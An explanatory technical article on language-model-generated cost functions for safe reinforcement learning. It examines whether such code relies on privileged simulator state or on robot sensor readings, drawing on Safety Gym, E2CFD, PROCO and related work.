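# Running generated cost code on perception instead of simulator state

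## What does a generated cost program read?

A cost program is a short piece of code that returns a positive number when an agent breaks a rule and zero otherwise. Researchers use these programs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward, because the reward alone often fails to keep the agent away from things it should avoid. People used to write cost programs by hand, but language models can now generate them from the text of the rule. The generated code usually reads the positions of objects from the memory of a physics simulator. A warehouse robot has no such memory, so its software has to estimate those positions from cameras and range sensors.

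Take the rule "stay at least 0.3 m from the hazard". A cost program for it needs five lines of Python:

```python
def cost(sim):
    robot = sim.data.get_body_xpos("robot")[:2]
    hazard = sim.data.get_body_xpos("hazard0")[:2]
    distance = np.linalg.norm(robot - hazard)
    return 1.0 if distance < 0.3 else 0.0
```

The call `get_body_xpos` returns the exact coordinates of a named body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The `[:2]` drops the height, so the program measures distance along the floor from the centre of the robot to the centre of the hazard. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI, uses the same call to find its hazards in its main source file, *engine.py*. The default hazard there has a radius of 0.3 and adds a cost of 1.0 for every step the robot spends inside it.

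Exact facts of this kind are called privileged state because the simulator has them but the deployed robot cannot read them. Two of the five lines read privileged state, and the other three are arithmetic.

### The rule as a constraint

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which assigns a second number to each state and action, and a limit on how much of that cost the agent may run up. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym, pose the training problem as

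$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where π is the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions), r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and d is the budget, the largest expected total cost per episode. The cost program computes c. A person has to choose d, and Safety Gym deliberately leaves it open.

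With a cost of 0 or 1, the total is the number of steps on which the agent broke the rule. A budget of 10 in an episode of 1,000 steps lets the robot spend one per cent of its time too close to the hazard. The budget also applies to an average, so nine clean episodes followed by one with 100 violations would pass. That may be tolerable if the hazard is a patch of mud, but it plainly isn't if the hazard is a person. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, or a separate limit for every state. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found in *AutoCost* that constrained methods still fail to reach zero violations when the budget is set to zero, and argued that the choice of cost function affects the outcome.

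How strict a budget is depends on the scale of the cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a later, similar benchmark, defines hazards as areas that incur a cost on entry. The benchmark's documentation gives a graded formula, in which the cost is proportional to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. With a radius of 0.3 and a multiplier of one, the cost per step is 0.01 at 0.29 m from the centre and 0.3 at the centre. The five-line program assigns a cost of 1.0 at both positions. Under the graded formula, a robot could stay at the centre for 33 steps before using up a budget of 10.

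To enforce the budget, many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost that changes during training. The agent maximises expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d. While the average cost in training is above the budget, λ grows and the penalty for violations increases; when the cost falls below the budget, λ shrinks, though never below zero. Ray and colleagues prefer this to a fixed penalty because nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. In their tests across 18 environments, adding a multiplier to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) cut constraint violations to 2.6 per cent of the unconstrained agent's, but also cut reward by about three quarters. *Safe Reinforcement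 Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) still uses the combination as a baseline. On a robot, λ responds to the cost that the program returns for the scene as perceived, so when that cost is wrongly zero, the multiplier adds no penalty.

### How a language model comes to write the code

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the step from text to cost as a function. It takes a sentence such as "stay at least 0.3 m from the hazard" and returns a cost function, which takes a state and an action and returns 0 or 1. For most of the field's history, a programmer with expert knowledge of the task wrote a separate cost function for every rule. Lou and colleagues avoided explicit code and had language models judge whether a text description of the scene resembled the prohibition.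 Others kept explicit code but generated it instead of having a programmer write it.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe *E2CFD* as the first framework, to their knowledge, to use a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. They name AutoCost and Eureka as close precursors. AutoCost searches for cost functions automatically, without a language model, while Eureka has a language model write reward functions after it receives the environment's complete source code.

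E2CFD's prompt contains the task description, the safety requirement, and the code of the original reward and cost functions. Wang and colleagues include the original code so that the model will match its style and reuse its variables. This matters for running the generated program on a robot, because if the original code gets the hazard's position from the simulator, a model that reuses its variables will write a program that does the same.

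The starting set combines the model's output with some rough cost functions written by people, which ensure a minimum quality. An automatic filter then removes candidates with syntax errors. A person alone judges whether the code states the right rule, and rejects functions that clearly contradict the safety requirement.

E2CFD trains an agent on each surviving candidate for only a preset number of early rounds, because full training would take too long, and then scores the partly trained agent. It uses the scores as weights to add the candidates together, then gives the combined function back to the language model for another round of generation. The language model also writes the scoring function, which saves labour. However, an error in its interpretation of the rule could then appear in both the cost function and the scoring function, leaving the human reviewer as the only check.

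In the last step Wang and colleagues add the cost directly to the reward:

$$R(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow R(s_t, a_t) + C(s_t, a_t).$$

Because the generated function is added to the reward, it has to return negative numbers inside the hazard to deter the agent, the reverse of the usual sign. Adding it to the reward also removes the budget from training. No multiplier adjusts the weight while the agent learns, so E2CFD uses the kind of fixed trade-off that Ray and colleagues warned against. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage because any standard algorithm can train on the modified reward. They leave the choice of weight to the search over candidate functions. The search partly answers the objection by trying several trade-offs and keeping the one that scores best, but a designer still cannot use it to predict, before training, which weight will give which level of safety.

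The results look good on the task Wang and colleagues chose. An agent trained with plain PPO ran into hazardous areas 0.22 times per episode, compared with 0 to 0.039 times with E2CFD, depending on the scoring function and how early the evaluation was done. Early evaluation took 8 to 11 per cent more training time than plain PPO, and late evaluation took 60 to 79 per cent more. But they tested only one task, using three random seeds and a simulated point-shaped robot in a layout where the hazards never moved. Safety Gym's standard environments shuffle the layout at the start of every episode so that agents cannot succeed by memorising it. Wang and colleagues fixed the positions to make the cost functions easier to interpret, which is a fair reason, but the results therefore don't show whether E2CFD would work for a robot that has to find the hazard before it can avoid it.

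The word "privileged" is used in two senses here. Wang and colleagues write that E2CFD needs only privileged access to the necessary information, meaning the descriptions and code that go into the prompt. They present this as a smaller requirement than Eureka's full source code. "Privileged state" refers instead to what the finished program reads at every step. A prompt that contains very little information can still produce code that queries the simulator a thousand times per episode.

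### What the simulator supplies for free

The line that fetches `"hazard0"` identifies the hazard by a name somebody typed when they built the scene, so the simulator never returns a vase or a shadow on the floor instead. The simulated agent's sensors also separate objects by class. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, each class of object has its own lidar (a sensor that measures distance in a ring of directions), and the lidar for vases detects only vases. On a real robot, a lidar return is a distance to a surface, and some other component has to work out what the surface belongs to.

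The coordinates in the simulator are also exact, up to floating-point precision. The program compares a distance with 0.3 m without allowing for error. It applies the full penalty to a robot at 0.299 m and none to a robot at 0.301 m, so an error of 2 mm can change the result.

The program also needs a list of hazards. Safety Gym's code loops over every hazard in the scene, including any behind the robot or on the far side of an obstacle. The agent observes much less. In the version of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task that contains hazards, it receives 48 task-specific numbers, 16 lidar readings for each of three kinds of object. Lou and colleagues point out that whoever writes a cost function for harmful objects must know about all of them, or an unexpected hazard may damage the agent. The list is complete by construction in simulation, but on a robot it includes only the hazards the sensors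 have detected so far.

The assumption about timing is the easiest to overlook. Both positions in the five-line program come from the same instant, and the simulator waits while the code runs. A robot that moves at 0.5 m/s and receives the hazard's position 0.2 s late can be 0.1 m closer to the hazard than the program calculates, a third of the distance the rule protects.

Names can obscure these dependencies, so one has to trace each value back to its source to find out whether a program depends on privileged state. OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, contains a function called `get_cost_from_obs_tensor`, which computes a hazard cost from an "observation". This observation holds the coordinates of every hazard relative to the robot, which the library copies from the simulator. The default lidar in Safety Gym computes its readings from the known positions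 of objects in the scene, without casting any rays. Safety-Gymnasium also offers a lidar that does cast rays, and according to its documentation, tasks become significantly more difficult with it.

### Wrong rule or wrong scene

A cost program can give the wrong answer for two unrelated reasons. In a translation error, the code states the wrong rule. In a grounding error, the code states the right rule about a wrongly perceived scene. (Grounding means connecting each variable in the program to something that can come from the robot's sensors.)

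The five-line program could easily contain a translation error. It measures the distance to the centre of the hazard. If the hazard is a disc with a radius of 0.3 m and the person who wrote the rule meant 0.3 m from its edge, the threshold should be 0.6, and the program assigns no cost in a ring where the robot is too close. The code also mentions only `hazard0`, so in a room with two hazards it ignores one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that language models often miss some of the task's requirements when prompts are incomplete, which is why they filter manually. Ray and colleagues discuss the broader worry that errors in designed cost functions could produce unsafe agents, and that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another.

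Now suppose the code is correct and the robot stands 0.25 m from the hazard, but its perception software places the hazard 0.35 m away. The true cost, which is what the program returns on the real state, is 1, but the measured cost is 0, so the violation is missed. If the two distances are swapped, the measured cost is 1 even though the robot keeps the rule, which is a false alarm. Nobody could find either error by reading the program, because both come from the perception software.

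Let c\*(s) be the cost that the rule's author intends in the real state s, c the program, and ŝ the perceived state. A translation error is a difference between c\*(s) and c(s), and a grounding error is a difference between c(s) and c(ŝ). The two errors can cancel. In the example above, a program with a mistaken threshold of 0.4 m would return the correct answer because 0.35 is less than 0.4, so a test that looked only at the final output would miss both errors. Testing the program on simulator states with known answers isolates translation errors, because ŝ equals s there. Testing for grounding errors requires comparing c(s) with c(ŝ) at the same moments.

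Better prompts and closer review can reduce translation errors but not grounding errors, which depend on the values the code receives. If the program takes the robot's observation as input, as the prompt in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) specifies, those values are raw readings. They could instead be position estimates from a detector that replaces the simulator.

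## Does the cost program still have to run outside the simulator?

A robot needs such a detector only if something has to compute the cost outside the simulator. If the designer uses the cost program only to train a policy in simulation, they can delete it before deploying the robot. They still need a cost from the real world if they want the robot to keep learning after deployment or want to check whether it keeps the rule.

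| Use of the program | Must the cost come from perception? | Time available | Which error matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only in simulation | No | As long as the simulator can wait | Neither, because measured cost equals true cost |
| Continued learning on the real robot | Yes | Until the next training update | Missed violation |
| Monitoring or shielding while the robot acts | Yes | Milliseconds | Missed violation, though frequent false alarms can make the robot useless |
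| Auditing recorded behaviour | Yes, but the auditor can add sensors | Hours or days | Missed violation |

The times are rough and follow from when each use needs the answer.

### Training only in simulation

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates how much reward or cost will follow from a given situation. The critic has no job after training, so it can use information that the robot will never have. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this an asymmetric actor–critic design (the actor is the policy). For the hazard rule, training would go like this:

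1. The simulator produces the readings that the robot's own sensors would give, and the policy chooses an action from those readings alone.
2. The cost program reads the exact positions of robot and hazard and returns the cost.
3. A cost critic, which also reads the exact positions, learns to predict the cost still to come. A reward critic does the same for reward.
4. The algorithm uses both predictions to adjust the policy. It favours actions that lead to more reward and penalises those that lead to more cost, with the multiplier λ as the weight on cost.
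5. The designer keeps the policy and throws away the cost program, both critics and λ.

*PIGDreamer* (2025) applies this design to costs. Its cost critic has the form

$$v_c(s_t^-, s_t^+) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C_t],$$

where s⁻ is a summary of the robot's own observations, s⁺ is the privileged information and C is an estimate of future cost. The policy receives only s⁻. It trains on imagined sequences of up to 15 steps, for which a learned predictor supplies the costs, and a Lagrangian method enforces the limit.

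The critic needs s⁻ as well as privileged state because the state of the world doesn't include what the agent has observed so far, as Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*. Two robots can stand at the same spot near the same hazard, but if only one has had the hazard in view, the other is more likely to drive into it. A critic that knew only the positions would predict the same cost for both.

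The design can also save computation. *Echo* (2026) trains its critic on simulator state, which takes little computation to read, whereas rendering camera images can take a lot. Only the visual policy goes onto the robot.

In teacher–student training, a related method, a teacher policy learns from privileged state, and a student then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from sensor readings. *SoloParkour* (2024) trains a privileged locomotion policy with constrained reinforcement learning and uses its recorded experience to train a policy that works from vision. The recordings satisfy the constraints because the privileged policy learned to satisfy them, but the vision policy may still violate them because it acts on less information.

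Generated reward code has already been used to train policies for real robots, though the code itself ran only in simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions from the simulator's source code and instructed it to include safety terms. The policy that rotated a cube in a real robot hand received current and past joint angles, but not the cube's position. For a four-legged robot, a teacher policy with privileged state supervised a student policy that used sensors available on the real machine. On a 5 m track, the resulting policies averaged 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for a human-designed configuration.

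Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, did something similar for a robot hand that turns objects using touch. They offered language models more than 70 simulator variables, and the best reward function from each of five models used 5 to 12 of them. The teacher received the object's exact pose and velocity. The student learned only to match the teacher's actions, so it needed neither the pose nor the reward code. Both studies used simulator state only during training.

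### What the policy still has to perceive

Even with the program deleted, the policy still has to solve the perception problem. A robot that has to stay 0.3 m from a hazard must still work out where the hazard is, and exact costs in training cannot help it avoid something its sensors don't detect. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) describes an observation gap between simulation and reality, in which simulated observations are often complete and clean while real ones have missing information and noise.

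Copying a privileged teacher can make this worse. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to find and pick up an object using only a wrist camera. The privileged expert had the object's exact position and went straight to it. A student that copied the expert learned to head for the centre of the workspace, and its success rate stalled at 80 per cent because objects in the corners stayed out of view. The researchers' method reached 100 per cent by learning to scan the workspace.

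The same thing could happen with a safety rule. A teacher with exact positions can pass a hazard at 0.31 m and incur no cost. A student that copies the route has a 1 cm margin, which is too small if it misjudges the hazard's position by 5 cm. Unlike pure imitation, training with a privileged cost critic at least penalizes the student for its own violations in simulation, which gives it a reason to slow down or keep its distance.

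Caution is of limited use when the robot cannot sense the obstacle at all. In one of Hu, Springer and colleagues' simulated tasks, a running robot without vision had to cross hurdles of random size and position. It learned a run-and-jump gait that reduced collisions, but reducing collisions would not be enough for a rule against hitting people. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives two remedies for when the student cannot infer what the teacher knows. The student can learn a robust response, or the designer can add sensors.

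### Learning on the real robot

If the robot continues to learn after it leaves the simulator, the cost has to be computed from sensor data. The algorithm can do this after recording a whole episode, as long as it finishes before the next policy update. The sensors can also be better than the robot's own, since a lab can put extra cameras around the workspace during training and remove them later.

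Two experiments took their training signal from perception. In both, that signal was a reward, and neither experiment put a limit on cost, so they are only indirect evidence about cost programs.

Hu, Springer and colleagues developed Scaffolder, a method that gives privileged sensors to the critic and other components used only in training. They tested it on Blind Pick, a simulated task in which an arm must find and lift a randomly placed block using only touch and the state of its gripper. Three cameras record the scene during training, but the policy never receives their images. The reward originally depended on exact distances between the gripper, the block and the goal. The researchers replaced the block's exact pose with an estimate made by locating the block in the camera images by colour. The estimate was noisy because the gripper sometimes hid part of the block.

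They trained policies on the estimated reward and scored them on the exact one. Scaffolder's total reward was about 200, compared with about 300 in the original task. The other methods also did worse, and only Scaffolder still picked up the block reliably.

Losing a third of the return is a lot for one coloured block in a tidy simulated scene. The gripper also hides the block when the two are close together, which is when a rule about distance would matter most. The same test design would suit a cost program very well, with the agent trained on the measured cost and its violations counted with the true cost. The size of the loss can't be applied to a cost program, because errors in a cost do a different kind of damage. The poor reward estimate lowered the robot's score by making it worse at its task, but a poor cost estimate could leave the reward high while the robot broke the rule. If perception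 missed a third of all violations, an agent with a measured cost of 10 would have broken the rule 15 times.

Hu, Wang and colleagues ran five of their eight tasks on physical robots. Their method trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on the actions that the critics rate highly. The policy maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(A(s,z,a)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid z)\big],$$

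where z summarises the robot's own observations, and A, the advantage, is the critics' estimate of how much better action a is than the usual choice in that situation. The constant β controls how strongly the advantage counts. The privileged state s affects only the weight, so the finished policy can run without it. The researchers also prove that critics restricted to z generally lead to a different objective, and so to a different policy.

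On real robots, the state s also has to come from perception. One small arm learned to pick up a sweet without vision, while a depth camera tracked the sweet's position during training. The arm lifted the sweet in 89 per cent of 40 trials, compared with 55 per cent for an otherwise identical method whose critics lacked the tracked position. For a larger arm that searched shelves and cabinets, the critics received bounding boxes and segmentation masks, which mark the object's outline in the image. Detectors also computed the reward from recorded demonstrations, so they didn't have to run in real time.

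Those detectors made many mistakes. Every search began with the object out of view, so the researchers treated a high reward in the first 30 per cent of an episode as a sign of mislabelling. By that test, 2.7 per cent of episodes in one bookshelf task had bad labels, against 68.8 per cent in another. The robot still grasped the object at the same rate in both tasks, 44.4 per cent, though each had fewer than 20 trials.

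A cost critic can take boxes, masks or position estimates as input, just as a reward critic can, but the test doesn't show that cost training can tolerate that much error. The test counts detections of an object that isn't there, which for a hazard would be false alarms, but not frames in which the detector overlooks an object that is there, which would be missed violations. Missed violations are more serious because the robot learns from them that it can break the rule without penalty, while false alarms mostly make it too cautious.

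### Monitoring while the robot acts

A runtime monitor evaluates the rule as the robot moves, and a shield also blocks or changes actions likely to break it. Both must finish each check before the robot has moved much further. The hand in *Text2Touch* runs at 20 steps a second, so a shield that checked every action would have 50 milliseconds to run perception and the cost program together. A learned safety filter, which uses a trained network to judge actions, would have the same time limit.

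Hu, Wang and colleagues used a detector at run time for a different purpose, to tell when the arm has found the object and should switch from their search policy to a general-purpose grasping policy. The system queries the detector every five timesteps and switches only after two detections in a row, because a single detection is sometimes false and switching too early would make the arm grasp at nothing.

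The same wait could be dangerous when the object is a hazard. At 20 steps a second, an object that appeared just after one check would not be detected a second time until almost half a second later. By then, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would have travelled nearly 0.25 m, most of the 0.3 m that the rule protects. A safety monitor would do better to react to the first detection and then check again.

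That makes false alarms more common. A monitor that runs 20 times a second and is wrong in 1 per cent of safe moments will raise about 12 false alarms a minute, and people will soon switch it off. A false alarm can also cause harm if it makes a shield stop a robot that is carrying something heavy or moving in traffic.

### Auditing recorded behaviour

An audit is the use that least needs speed. The auditor can run a slow detector, use later frames to work out what happened in earlier ones, and have a person check the difficult cases. False alarms take up some of that person's time. Missed violations are worse because nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

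An audit is also the way to find out whether a policy trained in simulation still keeps the rule on the robot. Da and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where ψ is a measure of performance that has to work identically in the simulator (s) and in the real world (r). If ψ is the total cost per episode, somebody has to compute that cost in the real world. A policy with a cost of 8 in simulation and 20 on the robot has a gap of −12, and has gone from inside a budget of 10 to twice over it. Nobody would learn this from its speed or its success rate.

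The hardware results for generated reward code are of that second kind. Ma and colleagues report walking speed, distance, cube rotation and time before a fall. Field and colleagues measure rotations per episode and time to termination. These are reasonable measures for reward functions, but they don't show whether a written prohibition still holds on a real robot. Constraint satisfaction can be measured on hardware. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for safe transfer from simulation, reports that its policies satisfied their constraints on two real robotic platforms without any training on them.

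The choice of sensors matters as much for an audit as for training. If the auditor uses only the robot's own camera, a hazard outside its view will be missing from both the policy's input and the audit, so the robot could break a rule and still appear to have kept it. A fixed camera overlooking the workspace could catch the violation.

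## Can the program be written to use only the robot's own sensor readings?

At every step, the policy receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way to avoid using the simulator's record is to have the language model write a cost program that takes this list as input. Xue, Yuan and colleagues do this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, with a method called PROCO. The language model receives a sentence stating the rule and a description of what each number in the observation means. It then writes a function, `get_cost(observation)`, which returns 1 if the situation is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

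Xue and colleagues work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. Recordings from real robots contain few violations, because operators step in before the robot hits anything. A recording may therefore end with the robot half a metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop. The robot hasn't committed a violation yet, so an algorithm that relies on the recorded costs will treat the situation as safe.

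PROCO fills this gap by using the recording to train several models that predict the next observation from the current one and an action. It then starts from recorded situations, tries slightly randomised actions and runs `get_cost` on the predicted observations. The algorithm learns from the predicted violations which situations to avoid. A program that called `get_body_xpos` couldn't run on these predictions, because there is no simulator to query. `get_cost` can run on a recording, a prediction or a live robot, as long as the numbers are in the right format. Xue and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

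### From metres to radar readings

Their main worked example is Push2, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot pushes a box to a goal among four hazards and four pillars. The prompt states that the robot is unsafe within 0.3 m of a hazard or in contact with a pillar. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page, the observation includes four sets of 16 lidar readings, one set each for the goal, the hazards, the pillars and the box. Xue and colleagues call them radars. Each reading covers a sector of 22.5 degrees, and an object at a distance of d metres, up to 3 m, produces the reading

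$$r = \frac{3-d}{3}.$$

A hazard at 0.3 m gives a reading of 0.90, and an empty sector gives 0. The rule about pillars is harder to translate because the robot has no touch sensor. The distance also doesn't fall to zero on contact, because a pillar has width, so the language model has to guess what distance counts as touching.

The prompt also asks for a conservative program, one that treats near-violations as unsafe. PROCO aims for a program that flags 10 to 30 per cent of the safe samples in the recording. OpenAI's o4-mini needed three attempts:

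| Draft | Hazard threshold | Pillar threshold | Result on safe samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 (0.30 m) | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 2% flagged, too few |
| Second | 0.80 (0.60 m) | 0.75 (0.75 m) | 40% flagged, too many |
| Third | 0.85 (0.45 m) | 0.80 (0.60 m) | Accepted |

Without its comments and input checks, the third draft comes down to this:

```python
def get_cost(obs):
    hazards, pillars = obs[-48:-32], obs[-32:-16]
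    return int(max(hazards) >= 0.85 or max(pillars) >= 0.80)
```

The largest reading in each set belongs to the nearest object of that class. The program ignores the direction, which the rule doesn't mention.

Each threshold in the third draft is exactly halfway between its values in the first two. The model's only feedback was the percentage of safe samples it had flagged and which way to move, so a few lines of ordinary search code could have found the same values. The language model's main contribution was in the first draft, where it picked out the right 32 numbers and converted metres into readings. Xue and colleagues accept that a human expert could write the function and refine it with the same feedback, but they prefer a language model because it saves labour.

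The first draft of the program depends heavily on how the observation is described. Safety-Gymnasium's page on objects gives the lidar formula as distance divided by maximum distance, the reverse of the one above. Its reference page for the code, *BaseTask*, matches Xue and colleagues, with an object at 90 per cent of the maximum distance reading 0.1. A language model that received the wrong formula would write a program that flags readings of 0.1 or less. Since empty sectors read 0, the program would classify nearly every situation as unsafe. Testing on recorded data would expose the mistake immediately.

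### The acceptance test

PROCO tests each draft in two stages:

1. The draft must flag every sample in a small set of known violations, which holds at most 100.
2. It must flag between 10 and 30 per cent of the samples in the safe recording.

If the draft fails either stage, the language model receives the percentage and tries again, up to ten times. If no draft passes, PROCO uses the one with the highest accuracy on the violations and a share of flagged safe samples closest to the target range. Training can therefore use a program known to miss violations.

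A perfect score on the first stage is modest evidence. If 100 independent samples produce no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The model has also already adjusted its thresholds to fit these samples, so a margin with a statistical guarantee would need separate data.

The samples also need labels. In the experiments, the benchmark supplies them, and it computes its costs from the exact state of the simulation. The program no longer takes privileged state as input, but its thresholds still depend on it. On a real robot, people would have to record and label up to 100 violations, or use better sensors to do so. Xue and colleagues treat the set of violations as optional, but without it only the second stage remains, and that stage cannot detect a miss.

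The range of 10 to 30 per cent also has a weakness, because it depends on who drove the robot. If a cautious operator hardly ever came within a metre of a hazard or a pillar, a threshold of 0.45 m would flag almost nothing, and the feedback would push it past a metre even though the rule and the danger had not changed. If the operator was reckless, the 30 per cent ceiling would keep the margin small.

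Deliberately flagging so many safe samples may seem odd, since each one is a false alarm under the original rule. Xue and colleagues do it because their prediction models become less reliable with every step into the future. PROCO learns a danger value Q, which should be positive wherever the robot can no longer avoid a violation. They prove that, for such a situation and under certain assumptions,

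$$Q \ge (1-\gamma^{t})\,h_{\min} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h_t] - \gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta.$$

Here h is negative or zero for a safe state and positive for an unsafe one, and h_min is its lowest value. The number of steps until a violation is most likely is t. The discount γ is slightly below 1, δ is an upper bound on the error of the prediction models, and K bounds how much that error can distort the expected violation.

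For example, suppose h is −1 or 1, γ is 0.99, Kδ is 0.1, and a violation is certain after t steps. If t is 1, the formula guarantees a Q of at least 0.88, so the algorithm classifies the situation as unsafe. If t is 10, the guaranteed minimum falls to about −0.10, and the algorithm may classify the situation as safe even though a violation is certain. A wider threshold reduces t because the predicted violation comes sooner.

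In its standard setting, PROCO predicts only one step ahead. When Xue and colleagues extended the predictions to five steps, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41 on the paper's scale. Almost all the increase came from navigation tasks, where the next observation is harder to predict.

### When the sensor measures something slightly different

A second example, Walker2d, is a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit of 2.3415. Its observation contains 17 numbers, and the ninth is the forward velocity of the torso, so checking the limit seems to require only one comparison.

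But the observation gives the velocity at the end of each step, and the robot can exceed the limit during a step and slow down before it ends. A program that receives only the final velocity cannot tell such a step from one in which the robot stayed within the limit throughout.

The first draft set its threshold 5 per cent below the limit, at about 2.22, and caught 98 of the 100 known violations. The second used a margin of 10 per cent and caught 99. The search ended with the third draft, which used a margin of 15 per cent and a threshold of 1.99.

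Each of these drafts translated the rule correctly and even added some caution, but the first two still missed violations because the sensor doesn't measure exactly what the rule limits. A wider margin catches more of them, but it also forbids speeds between 1.99 and 2.34 on steps where the robot never broke the limit, which reduces the reward in a task that rewards speed. A sensor that recorded the highest velocity within each step would make most of that margin unnecessary.

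### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline safe reinforcement learning algorithms, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. They tested the modified algorithms on 12 navigation tasks and five speed-limit tasks. For each task, they removed all violations from the training data and kept 100 of them for the acceptance test. Every score is an average over 20 episodes and three random seeds.

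| Algorithm | Average cost, without and with PROCO | Average reward, without and with | Tasks counted as safe, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0, 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.11 | 1, 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99, 1.44 | 0.38, 0.19 | 2, 8 |

Costs are divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if the result is at most 1, which allows up to 10 violating steps per episode. Xue and colleagues' formal problem allows none. FISOR still broke the rule on about 6 steps per episode with PROCO, compared with about 107 without it.

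The paper describes the gains as safety improvements of over 400 per cent, and of more than 1,000 per cent for FISOR. Those percentages are the absolute drop in scaled cost multiplied by 100. The ordinary percentage reductions are still large, at 94 per cent for FISOR, 86 per cent for CAPS and 79 per cent for LSPC.

The loss of reward is also large, at 72 per cent for FISOR, 71 per cent for CAPS and 50 per cent for LSPC. A reward of 0 matches the worst episode in the original data and 1 the best, so an average of 0.14 means the robot gets little done. On two button-pressing tasks, FISOR with PROCO scored 0.01 and −0.03. A robot that did not move would also break few rules. Some loss is inevitable when the unconstrained reward came partly from driving through hazards, but these results do not show how much of the loss was necessary for safety and how much came from the extra margin.

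The half-cheetah task, which also has a speed limit, suggests that the margin can lower the reward without reducing the cost. When Xue and colleagues stopped asking the language model for a conservative program, FISOR's reward rose from 0.48 to 0.81 and the cost stayed at zero. On Push2, however, removing the margin raised the cost from 0.30 to 3.98 for one type of robot and from 0.04 to 3.00 for the other. Averaged over all tasks, leaving out the conservative instruction raised the cost from 0.60 to 1.51, while removing the acceptance test and its feedback raised it to 1.45. Neither change affected the average reward much.

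More rounds of feedback helped on average, lowering the cost from 1.45 with none to 1.35 with at most one, 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. Results on single tasks were much less consistent. On Push2 with the car-like robot, the cost rose from 1.19 with no feedback to 3.77 with five rounds, then fell to 0.04 with ten. With three seeds per task, much of this variation could be chance.

The choice of language model made some difference to the cost. Programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as those from o4-mini, with an average cost of 0.61, while programs from DeepSeek R1 had an average cost of 0.97. The average reward was 0.14 for all three models. Telling the model that it was an expert Python programmer had little effect.

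PROCO made policies less safe in a few cases. On Walker2d, LSPC had no violations by itself but reached a cost of 2.08 with PROCO, and CAPS went from 0.39 to 2.83, so both moved from safe to unsafe. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO cannot make a positive danger value zero or negative, however poor the prediction models are. But their proof concerns the values for recorded situations, and a policy trained on those values can still behave worse. The mismatch between sensor and rule on Walker2d may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the increases, since FISOR's cost on the same task fell from 5.71 to 0.58.

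### Who sorted the readings?

The finished Push2 program never calls the simulator, so in that narrow sense PROCO has removed privileged state. But the program works only if the hazards' readings are in one block of 16 numbers and the pillars' readings are in another, and in Safety-Gymnasium the simulator sorts them this way.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the default lidar fills the hazard block by going through the hazards in the scene and converting each one's known position into a reading. OmniSafe's `get_lidar_from_coordinate` function does the same from stored coordinates.

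The conversion keeps almost all the information the rule needs. Rearranging the formula gives d = 3(1 − r), so the largest hazard reading gives the exact distance to the nearest hazard within 3 m. Testing for a reading of 0.90 or more is therefore the same as testing `distance < 0.3` in the five-line program, except when the distance is exactly 0.3. The language model has converted the rule to different units, but the information still comes from the simulator.

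Push2 would be impossible without sorting the readings by object, because the robot has to touch the box but must not touch the pillars. An ordinary lidar returns all its readings in a single unlabelled block, so a program that used them to penalize touching the pillars would also penalize pushing the box. In Push1, the easier version of the task, touching the pillar incurs no cost.

Sorting by class also lets the simulated sensor detect things that a real one couldn't. The hazard lidar ignores every other class, so a hazard behind the box registers as clearly as one in the open. On a real robot, the box it is pushing would block part of the view ahead. A real lidar could also miss a hazard in the open, because Safety-Gymnasium defines hazards as areas that the robot can enter without colliding with anything. If the area were a wet patch on a warehouse floor, a lidar scanning horizontally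 would pass over it.

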